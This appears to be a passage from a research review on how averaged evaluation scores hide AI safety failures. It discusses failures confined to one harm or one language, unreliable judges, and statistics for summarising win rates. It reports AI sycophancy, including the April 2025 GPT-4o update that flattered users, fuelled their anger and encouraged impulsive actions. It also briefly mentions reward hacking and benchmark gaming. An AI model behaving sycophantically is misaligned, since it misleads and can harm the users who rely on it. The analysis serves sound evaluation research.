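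They also propose that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms. As evidence, they found that the answers of an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. But the sycophancy test used short arithmetic problems, and the reward hacking test used varied programming and writing tasks, so the sycophancy answers would probably be more alike even if the models had neither fault. The paper also first calls emergent misalignment coherent, then groups it with the brittle faults after it declines. Unless someone measures coherence before training, the idea can explain any result, including the reversal on the 70B models.

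A third explanation is that ordinary alignment training protects a model. Sycophancy rose sharply in base Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. This large difference comes from only one pair of models. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B also appear to be base models, and together with GPT-OSS they averaged an increase of only about 0.3 points. Something particular to the base Llama model may matter more than the lack of alignment training.

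The increase under ACT and BCT conflicts with the improvement that Irpan and colleagues found. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually gave good answers to clean prompts, whereas their own models were already sycophantic, so the training may have copied the fault. This explanation is hard to follow because the clean prompt in their example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. Lost arithmetic ability is another possible cause, given the low MMLU scores.

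Other studies also report benefits. Gautam and Shah found in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* that BCT reduced misbehaviour that appears only under certain prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) report safety gains from another version of the technique in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. These results are compatible with Africa and Mani's advice to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to retest the model afterwards at the size the developer plans to deploy. The reversal at 70B is a good reason to retest at deployment size even if none of their explanations is right.

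## Safety failures confined to one harm, language or behaviour

Africa and Mani combined four faults into one count, which hid the fact that sycophancy often rose under consistency training. A total can also hide a failure confined to one type of harm or one language. If nobody tests for a behaviour, failures in it won't appear even when every result is reported separately.

### Six harms in one average

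*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's harmful answers. A router classifies each answer by which of six harms it contains, then activates an aligner, a small add-on to the model trained to correct that harm. Two judge models, Llama 70B and Mixtral 24B, compared the corrected answers with the originals on three datasets. A win rate of 50% is a bad result here because it means the judge chose the correction only as often as the harmful original.

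The main text gives one win rate per dataset, averaged over the six harms, and the appendix breaks it down by harm. The next table shows the BeaverTails results for two versions of the system, both built on Granite 3.3 8B. For the trained-router version, Campbell and colleagues trained the aligners first and froze them while training the router, whereas for the cold-start version they trained everything together. The means in the table are recalculated from the appendix breakdown.

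| Harm | Trained router, Llama judge | Trained router, Mixtral judge | Cold start, Llama judge | Cold start, Mixtral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 88 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Profanity | 71 | 68 | 76 | 63 |
| Sexual content | 49 | 56 | 71 | 43 |
| Social bias | 80 | 81 | 91 | 88 |
| Unethical behaviour | 100 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Violence | 86 | 87 | 93 | 90 |
| Mean | 79 | 77 | 83 | 75 |

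The average of 79 does not show that the trained-router system was useless for sexual content, at least under the Llama judge. It also does not show how much the choice between the two versions depends on this one harm. The cold-start version scores four points higher on average under the Llama judge and two points lower under the Mixtral judge. When sexual content is excluded, the two versions are within one point of each other under both judges.

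The judges' results differ even more on SafeRLHF, another of the datasets. The cold-start system's corrections of sexual content won 83% of comparisons with Llama as the judge and 48% with Mixtral. This 35-point gap shrinks to six points in the average over six harms. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which judge was right.

The score for a single harm may rest on few answers. Campbell and colleagues show the number of answers for each harm only in charts, but the published percentages for sexual content are consistent with about 57 answers on BeaverTails, 29 on SafeRLHF and 15 on HarmfulQA, the third dataset. With 57 answers, the standard error is between six and seven points, which is small enough to show that the score of 49 is well below those for the other harms, but too large to show whether the system is slightly better or worse than doing nothing. The BeaverTails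 test set has 3,712 examples, so an average over examples would have given sexual content less than 2% of the weight, compared with a sixth in the average over harms.

The aligner for sexual content did better when Campbell and colleagues tested it without the router, with win rates of 81% and 63% from the two judges. Routing errors could explain the lower win rates with the router. If the router misclassifies a harmful answer as harmless, the system can return it unchanged, and an unchanged answer can't win a comparison with the original. Campbell and colleagues report good routing overall, with F1 scores above 80% (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct). But they weight this score by the size of each category, so poor routing of a rare harm would barely affect it.

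On HarmfulQA, the trained-router system's lowest result for any harm is 93%, close to its mean of 97%, so the average represents each harm fairly well. The averages also show a more general problem, as the full system does worse than simply asking the original Granite model to correct the answer. On SafeRLHF, with the Llama judge, the original 8B model averages 98.5% and the trained-router system averages 88%.

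*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested how well models recognise harmful answers and reported the results by benchmark. The instruction-tuned Granite 3.3 8B had F1 scores of 0.80 on both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, and 0.85 on a test of harmful responses from the XSTest suite. It scored only 0.36 on a related XSTest task about refusals, because it found just 22% of the cases it should have. The mean of the four scores is 0.70, which would suggest a moderately good detector, even though the model did well on three tests and failed the fourth.

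Results broken down by benchmark can still hide a weakness on one type of harm. Campbell and colleagues' main chart also separates the benchmarks, but it does not show the weakness on sexual content. BeaverTails covers 14 categories of harm, so Azmat and colleagues' result of 0.80 on that benchmark could hide a similar weakness.

### Safety training in ten languages

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on their own and with each of 13 safety methods. The tests used 315 harmful requests from the MultiJail benchmark and 500 from PKU-SafeRLHF, each in ten languages. The training data covered only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o classified every answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The failure rate counts both unsafe and invalid answers.

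The table gives percentage failure rates on MultiJail for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ORPO is a preference-optimization method that needs no reference model, and rDPO is Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO. MPO was designed for multilingual safety and uses the model's behaviour in a dominant language to guide its behaviour in others. In Self-Defense, the model checks its own answer, without any training. Qin and colleagues' own method, self-distillation, uses two copies of the model. One is given the request only in a language such as Bengali, and it learns to match the other, which is also given the English version and reasons in English first.

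| Method | Average | English | Swahili | Worst language | Average without Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2 | 2.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 (Swahili) | 15.8 |
| ORPO | 11.1 | 0.6 | 77.5 | 77.5 (Swahili) | 3.7 |
| MPO | 11.8 | 5.4 | 14.9 | 22.2 (Bengali, Javanese) | 11.5 |
| Self-Defense | 15.6 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 42.5 (Thai) | 15.7 |
| rDPO | 6.1 | 1.0 | 29.5 | 29.5 (Swahili) | 3.5 |
| Self-distillation (on-policy) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 (Javanese) | 1.8 |

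ORPO almost halved the average failure rate but raised the number of failures in Swahili from 219 to 244 out of 315. The increase is 2.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. On the PKU-SafeRLHF requests, the average also fell, from 15.8% to 10.3%, while the Swahili rate rose from 65.2% to 72.8%. SimPO, another preference method, shows the same pattern on both sets of requests, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen.

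Grouping the languages by how much training text exists for them would not have revealed the problem. Qin and colleagues class Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource languages. ORPO reduced the average failure rate over these three from 41% to 27%, mainly because the rate for Javanese fell from 39.4% to 1.3%, even though Javanese, like Swahili, was not in the training data.

ORPO has a slightly better average than MPO, but MPO does much better in its worst language. A developer whose users might speak any of the ten languages would have good reason to choose MPO. A developer serving only English speakers would choose ORPO if safety were the only concern.

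Safety can also get worse in a high-resource language. Self-Defense reduced the average failure rate by more than five points but raised the number of failures in English from 8 to 46. Most products based on such a model probably have far more English-speaking than Swahili-speaking users, so people could easily receive more harmful or useless answers even though the unweighted average fell.

rDPO has the lowest average of the ordinary preference methods, but it seems to have damaged the model. Its score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 48.2% to 22.9%, which is about what guessing would give. The self-distilled model scored 48.2%, so it became safer in every language without this loss.

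### Translation errors and judging errors

Badly translated requests are unlikely to explain much of the high failure rate in Swahili. Native speakers checked the MultiJail translations, while GPT-4o translated the PKU-SafeRLHF requests, yet the original Llama-3 model had similar Swahili failure rates on both. The methods also answered the same requests, so bad translations can't explain why one method failed on 4% of them and another on 77%. A judge that misreads Swahili could also produce a high failure rate.

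The model's poor Swahili is a bigger problem. After Qin and colleagues applied another version of their method to Qwen-3-8B, its failure rate in Swahili was still 63.8%, by far the highest of the ten languages. But invalid answers made up 57.1 points of this, and unsafe answers only 6.7. If those invalid answers didn't count, the model's average failure rate would fall from 9.9% to 4.2% and its worst language would be Javanese, at 17.5%. Qin and colleagues say that invalid answers are negligible for the other models and languages. Invalid answers are useless to a Swahili speaker, but they need a different remedy from unsafe ones.

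*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this confusion by comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This measures the model's preferences but not what a user would read. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) instead recommends reporting how often the model replies in the language of the prompt, alongside the failure rate.

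Qin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, by having GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 judge the PKU-SafeRLHF answers as well. All three agreed on 85% of the answers. Self-distillation reduced failures according to every judge, but the order of the other methods depended on the judge. On Llama-3, for example, rDPO ranked sixth by GPT-4o's judgments and second by GPT-5.5's. The published comparison averages over languages, so it doesn't show whether the judges agree about Swahili.

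Qin and colleagues also had five people check 1,956 answers, and the people agreed with GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. This is weaker evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy than it seems, because all the answers came from models trained with Qin and colleagues' own method, and GPT-4o rated about 94% of that method's answers safe. A checker who called every answer safe would therefore have agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. The checkers also read English machine translations, which could have lost or corrected whatever was wrong in the original answers.

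*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which government AI institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. They used human evaluators who could read the original answers. The full English set has 699 prompts covering five kinds of harm, though some languages had only part of it. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. In every language, both models scored within about 10–15% of their English results.

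An automated judge could have made a gap of that size appear or disappear. Its verdicts differed from human verdicts on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Japanese has plenty of training text, so poor judging isn't confined to low-resource languages. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers, which makes a model look safer than it is.

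*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, also estimates judge quality. On a sample of 3,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators with an average kappa of 0.63 across languages, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is enough to detect large differences between languages but leaves small ones in doubt.

Translation caused subtler problems in the joint exercise. One prompt asked for help violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so the translated request was no longer harmful. The models also rarely replied fully in Cantonese. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly reflects its safety in English and Mandarin.

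Safety results also depend on how a study scores confused answers. In the French tests, annotators found answers that were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request. Qin and colleagues would probably have counted some of these as invalid, and therefore as failures, so a model that understands a language poorly could look safe in one study and unsafe in the other.

Reporting scores separately by language and by harm can still hide a failure that depends on both. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Each language's overall score averages these results with better ones on other harms, and the overall jailbreak score averages them with better ones in other languages.

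### Languages left out of the test

When Qin and colleagues compared ORPO with MPO, ORPO had the higher failure rate in its worst language, but only because they included Swahili. If they had tested only the other nine languages, ORPO would have looked much better on both measures, with an average failure rate of 3.7% against MPO's 11.5% and a worst-language rate of 10.8% against 22.2%.

The institutes in the joint exercise picked languages in which they had native speakers and linguistic expertise. This makes the results more reliable but leaves out languages that no participating institute can assess. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, describes Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo as lacking any earlier systematic safety evaluation, although other language benchmarks include them. Igala doesn't appear in any major multilingual benchmark.

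Models tend to be hardest to test, and most likely to have safety problems, in languages with little training text, so they are probably less safe on average in the untested languages than in the tested ones. The joint exercise is also little reassurance about current models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates it to February 2025 and found no published exercise by the same network after July 2025.

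Translating existing prompts fills only some of the gaps in test coverage. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls for tests that go beyond translated benchmarks, partly because harmful requests can take culturally specific forms that English safety training doesn't cover. A test set translated from English into Swahili can omit harmful requests that Swahili speakers would make.

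### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the tests that failed to prevent the release.

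OpenAI had run several kinds of test before the launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test things like mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good.

- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it.

- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

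- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

None of the deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the launch process. The expert testers were not explicitly told to look for it either. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results from the other tests over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

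The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and this took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

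The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI tentatively believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even a good sycophancy test could therefore have missed the problem if it was run on each change separately, though a test of the final model might have caught it.

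Reporting the worst result instead of the average would probably not have revealed the sycophancy, because none of the tests measured it. OpenAI doesn't publish the scores, and "generally looked good" leaves room for a poor result somewhere, but that result would have been for something else. A larger A/B test that measured the same thing wouldn't have helped either. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model can get better ratings, and more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. The win rates in earlier sections have the same weakness if the judge prefers flattering answers.

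OpenAI's account suggests that the lack of a sycophancy test was only part of the failure. The company also gave too little weight to a warning from its expert testers. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to stop a launch. If it had used a sycophancy test the same way, a bad score might not have changed the decision to launch.

The missing sycophancy test was also easy to think of, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. Comparing the behaviours in the Model Spec with the launch tests would have revealed the gap, though this method would not reveal problems that nobody had yet written down. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything.

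OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to expert testing, publish known limitations with each update, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release.

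How much these changes help depends on what the new tests contain. A model could pass an arithmetic test like Africa and Mani's and still encourage someone to act on an angry impulse. Volunteers may miss this problem, because people who sign up to give feedback on a new model may use it differently from people who turn to it for personal advice. OpenAI says such advice had become much more common over the previous year and had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

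## What each summary of the cells shows and hides

The studies described so far summarised their results in different ways. Cho and colleagues gave a mean and a minimum over 57 cells, Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, and Africa and Mani counted the runs that improved. Corrado and colleagues measured how far a model fell short of a specialist, which is a form of regret. Each summary suits a different decision and can hide a failure that another would reveal.

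In the table below, w₁, …, wₙ are a method's win rates in the n cells, and w₍₁₎, …, w₍ₙ₎ are the same win rates sorted from lowest to highest.

| Summary | Formula | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ | Expected win rate on a known mixture of cells | The weights don't match actual use |
| Minimum | w₍₁₎ | Lowest win rate on any mixture | The lowest cell is small and was unlucky |
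| Lower quantile | w₍ₖ₎ | The level that all but k − 1 cells reach | The k − 1 cells below it are disastrous |
| Tail average | (w₍₁₎ + … + w₍ₖ₎) / k | Average result in the k worst cells | One terrible cell sits among k − 1 ordinary ones |
| Geometric mean | (w₁ × … × wₙ)^(1/n) | Overall level, with extra weight on very low results | A result near zero is due to chance |
| Share below baseline | (number of cells with wᵢ < 50) / n | How often the method loses | Small losses are common and large ones rare, or the reverse |
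| Regret | bᵢ − wᵢ, where bᵢ is the best method's win rate in cell i | What a developer gives up by not using the best method there | The comparison omits a strong rival |

### The tail average as a cautious guarantee

The tail average equals the minimum when k is 1 and the plain mean when k is n. It never falls as k rises, because each added cell is at least as high as those already included. It therefore lies between the minimum and the mean.

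Suppose a developer doesn't know how use will divide among the cells, but is confident that no cell will make up more than a share c of it. The lowest possible average win rate then comes from giving weight c to the worst cell, then to the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Any other permitted weights would move some weight from a lower cell to a higher one, which can't reduce the average. If c is 1/k, this lowest average is the mean of the k lowest cells.

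In the 57-cell table, the six lowest cells average 47.4 for PLC-DPO, 43.9 for γ-PO and 20.7 for ROPO. Each figure is the guaranteed average for a developer who expects no cell to exceed a sixth of use. With a cap of one tenth, the guarantee would be the mean of the ten lowest cells, which is 48.4 for PLC-DPO and 45.1 for γ-PO, rather than the mean of the lowest tenth of the table, which is about six cells.

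γ-PO has the higher minimum, 42.5 against 41.2, but this advantage disappears as soon as a second cell counts. PLC-DPO's two lowest win rates are 41.2 and 47.3, while γ-PO's are both 42.5. PLC-DPO's guarantee is therefore better whenever 41.2c + 47.3(1 − c) is above 42.5, which is true for any c below 0.79. Only a developer who thought that a single cell might make up more than 79% of use would have a reason to prefer γ-PO.

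Averaging the six lowest cells reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. A method exactly as good as DPO everywhere would average about 44 on its six lowest cells if the errors were independent. γ-PO's average of 43.9 is about the same, and PLC-DPO's 47.4 is clearly better.

### The 57 cells under ten summaries

The next table gives ten summaries of the published cells. The lower quantile is the sixth-lowest cell. The average shortfall is measured from 50, so a cell at 44 counts as 6 and any cell at 50 or above counts as zero. The last column shows the scores for DPO compared with itself.

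| | PLC-DPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO | γ-PO | RE-PO | ROPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 59.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 44.1 | 50 |
| Median | 58.5 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 50 |
| Mean of the middle 29 cells | 58.6 | 49.9 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 50 |
| Sixth-lowest cell | 49.4 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 43.4 | 25.1 | 50 |
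| Mean of the six lowest | 47.4 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 20.7 | 50 |
| Lowest cell | 41.2 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 12.7 | 50 |
| Cells below 50 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 30 | 34 | 29 | 0 |
| Average shortfall below 50 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 17.9 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 60.0 | 49.4 |

PLC-DPO is the best of the six methods on every summary except the lowest cell. The second-best method depends on the summary. rDPO is second on the mean, the geometric mean and the largest regret. Dr.DPO is second on the sixth-lowest cell, the number of losses and the two middle measures. γ-PO is second on the mean of the six lowest cells and the average shortfall.

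ROPO ranks slightly ahead of γ-PO by number of losses, with 29 against 30, although its average shortfall is almost six times as large. γ-PO's 30 losses out of 57 are also close to the half expected by chance for a method equal to DPO.

The geometric mean differs little from the ordinary mean here, even for ROPO, because no win rate is near zero. It had a much stronger effect in Chen and colleagues' search, where some results were close to zero.

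### Why γ-PO has a good worst cell

γ-PO's win rate is within three points of 50 in 46 of the 57 cells, whereas PLC-DPO's is that close in only 18. A method that hardly changes the model can't lose badly to DPO. Suppose it gives the same answer as DPO on 80% of prompts and loses on four fifths of the rest. The identical answers are ties, so its win rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44, even though most of its changes made the answers worse. Whether γ-PO's answers are often identical to DPO's is unknown, and its gains and losses may simply cancel.

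DPO compared with itself is the extreme case. Cho and colleagues generated each answer without random sampling, so DPO would tie with itself on every prompt and score exactly 50 in every cell.

A developer could game the minimum by staying close to DPO, for example by using the ROPO model for a random one in ten prompts and the DPO model for the rest. The lowest win rate would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 12.7 = 46.3, higher than the minimum of any of the six methods, and the mean would be 49.7, the same as γ-PO's. Mixing a method with the baseline in this way always raises a minimum that is below 50.

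Regret also counts missed gains, so it shows this kind of caution. γ-PO's largest regret is 49.7 points, in the cell where Mistral, trained on HH-Golden, answers HH-RLHF prompts. PLC-DPO's score in that cell is a suspicious 99.4, but without the cell γ-PO's largest regret would still be 45.7. PLC-DPO's largest regret is 17.9, in a cell where rDPO did better.

The best of six measured win rates is often partly due to luck, which makes the other methods' regret look larger than it is. Average regret also ranks the methods in the same order as mean win rate. The highest win rates in each cell average 63.3, so a method's average regret is always 63.3 minus its mean win rate.

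### Interquartile means and performance profiles

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have long had to summarise uneven scores. They often test an algorithm on dozens of video games, with only a few training runs for each. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, scaled the scores so that 0 was random play and 1 was an average human. Two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, James Bond, which inflated their means. The median avoids this inflation, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it.

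Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see how many a researcher would need. The median required 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement, while the interquartile mean required far fewer. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because easy games such as Breakout and Boxing would otherwise dominate the mean.

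Trimming doesn't determine how much weight each task gets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests altered versions of games and averages the scores within each game before averaging across games, so that a game with many versions doesn't count more. Averaging within each training dataset first would cut PLC-DPO's lead over rDPO from 5.0 points to about 3.5.

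The fourth row of the table above gives the interquartile mean, which leaves out the 14 highest and 14 lowest cells. This lowers rDPO from 55.5 to 49.9, because the trimming removes 14 of its 15 cells on HH-Golden. A developer who planned to train on HH-Golden would lose the most relevant results.

The result for ROPO is more worrying. Its 14 lowest cells average 27, and without them it scores 48.7, only a point below γ-PO. Trimming also hid failures in *SUN* (2026), a study of how learning programs explore. One version of its method collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. It came second on the interquartile mean, which excluded those runs, but fifth on the median. An interquartile mean is a reasonable guide to typical performance but a poor choice for safety, where the discarded failures may be the main reason for testing.

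A performance profile discards nothing. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, it is a curve showing the share of results above each threshold τ:

P(τ) = (number of results above τ) / (total number of results).

The next table gives points on this curve for four of the methods, as numbers of cells out of 57.

| Method | Above 45 | Above 50 | Above 55 | Above 60 | Above 70 | Above 80 |
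|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 56 | 49 | 35 | 25 | 13 | 2 |
| rDPO | 44 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| γ-PO | 53 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ROPO | 36 | 28 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

γ-PO's curve is above PLC-DPO's only for thresholds between 41.2 and 42.5. That narrow strip is its entire advantage on the lowest cell. PLC-DPO and rDPO are level at 70, and rDPO is ahead at 80. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such curves for distinguishing broadly competent algorithms from those that excel on only a few tasks, and rDPO's curve fits the second description. The curve doesn't show which cells are which, however. All eight of PLC-DPO's losses occurred after training on Nectar or ORPO-mix, and a reader would need the full table to find that out.

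An older kind of profile compares each method with its rivals. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, divided each program's solving time on a problem by the fastest program's time, then plotted the share of problems each program solved within a given multiple of the fastest time. They wanted to avoid averages because a few hard problems can dominate them and because there is no natural value to enter when a program fails to solve a problem. In one test, the curves showed both that LOQO was the fastest program on about 61% of problems and that SNOPT, given enough time, solved more problems than LOQO did, over 90%. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) counts these profiles among the most widely used tools in the field.

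The equivalent for win rates is the number of cells in which a method comes within a given distance of the best one. PLC-DPO is within five points of the best in 45 cells and γ-PO in 18. Adding or removing a competing method can change this profile, unlike the first kind.

### Adding competitors

Such changes can reverse the order of two methods whose own results stay the same. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat other models, counting every opponent on every task.

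| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order with D added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B both have 10 wins and C has 7. D never changes the order of the other three on any task, but B beats it nine times and A only six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, apparently by mistake.)

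The same thing happens in the 57-cell table if one ranks methods by how often they come first. Without PLC-DPO, ROPO comes first in 23 cells and rDPO in 22. With PLC-DPO, rDPO leads ROPO by 16 to 11, not counting one tie. PLC-DPO takes more first places from ROPO than from rDPO because PLC-DPO and ROPO both do well on UltraFeedback. The win rates of ROPO and rDPO don't change, so a developer choosing between those two learns nothing new about them.

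Zhang and Hardt connect these reversals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections. If tasks are voters and models are candidates, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that adding a third model must not change the order of the other two. Cho and colleagues' mean and minimum avoid this problem because each method's win rates come from comparisons with DPO and don't depend on the other five methods.

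### Adding or changing tasks

Averages have a different weakness, which is that noisy labels reduce a task's influence on the comparison between models. Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on a task with two possible answers, and someone replaces half the labels with random ones. The expected scores become 70% and 65%, so the task contributes half as much to the difference between the models' averages.

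Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of label noise that would change a ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, they could reverse the order of 54% of pairs among 100 models and move one model by about 85 places. Even when they kept at least half of each task's labels, they could move a model by about 45 places. These are worst cases, so ordinary errors in a benchmark would probably have much smaller effects.

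Across seven benchmarks and three artificial ones, the overall rankings were easier to disturb when the order of the models varied more from task to task (a correlation of 0.96). This makes sense, because if the order were the same on every task, changing how much each task counted would not change the overall ranking.

More tasks would not necessarily solve the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, accepts that more independent tasks would stabilise a ranking, but notes that tasks in one benchmark often share data sources and design choices, and that different subsets produce different winners. The 57 cells have the same limitation. An eighth test set for the same trained models would give more information about those models, but none about what would happen with another training dataset.

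The choice of summary also affects which cells developers gain most from gaming. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's own data as manipulating the vote among tasks. A point gained in any cell raises an equally weighted mean by the same amount, so a developer who wanted a better mean would work on the easiest cell to improve. To raise the minimum, the developer would have to improve the lowest cell.

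### The case for one headline number

The best argument for a single number is that fuller summaries often don't settle which method is better. Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles but acknowledge that the curves usually cross when there are many tasks, so a precise comparison still needs a number. Developers also have to choose one method. If researchers choose which number to report before they see the results, they can't later pick the summary that makes their method look best. This matters because three different methods can take second place in the 57-cell table, depending on the summary.

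But a summary chosen in advance may still not suit every reader. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual averaging over tasks as implicitly utilitarian, since a gain on one task can offset an equal loss on another. Few patients would accept worse medical advice in exchange for better casual conversation. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the ranking of algorithms depended on the measure. Newer algorithms tended to do better on the median and interquartile mean but worse on games where they were still below human level.

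One alternative is to let readers choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria and rank them by the weights each user requests. This works well for readers who know how they will use a model, but is less helpful to those who don't.

A headline number seems most defensible when the main summaries agree. In the 57-cell table, a developer using almost any of them would choose PLC-DPO from the six methods. But a developer whose data resembled Nectar would not learn from any of the ten summaries that PLC-DPO does about as well as DPO on Nectar.

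## What a reporting standard should require

No general rule requires researchers to report the worst cell, or any individual cell, when they publish a new training method. Governments, researchers and an industry consortium have proposed standards for reporting AI evaluations. Some call for results by group, task or type of harm, but generally not for the worst result.

### Existing rules and proposals

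Burnell and colleagues ended their critique of aggregate scores with four guidelines for anyone who evaluates AI systems. Researchers should break results down by every feature of the task that they know or suspect affects performance, and explain how they combined the results. They should design benchmarks that vary these features systematically. They should release every recorded result for each system on each test item, along with the items and their labels. The guidelines are only recommendations, and they don't mention a worst case, though a reader could calculate one from the item-level results. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

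*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a common format for these releases. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items. Each record contains the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the scores. This proposal isn't binding either. It calls for benchmark authors and evaluators to release the data that any summary would be based on, but doesn't prescribe a particular summary.

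A breakdown chosen in advance may not be enough, as one of the paper's examples shows. Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark is meant to test deduction with questions like "What is Emily afraid of?", where Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. A statistical analysis sorted the questions into three clusters by which models tended to get them right. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Scores on the task therefore seem to depend partly on how readily a model names a particular animal. Few evaluators would have thought to break down accuracy by answer.

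OpenEval's format links each response to one model, but a win rate compares answers from two. To cover win rates in alignment research, the format would need a small addition that links each verdict to both answers.

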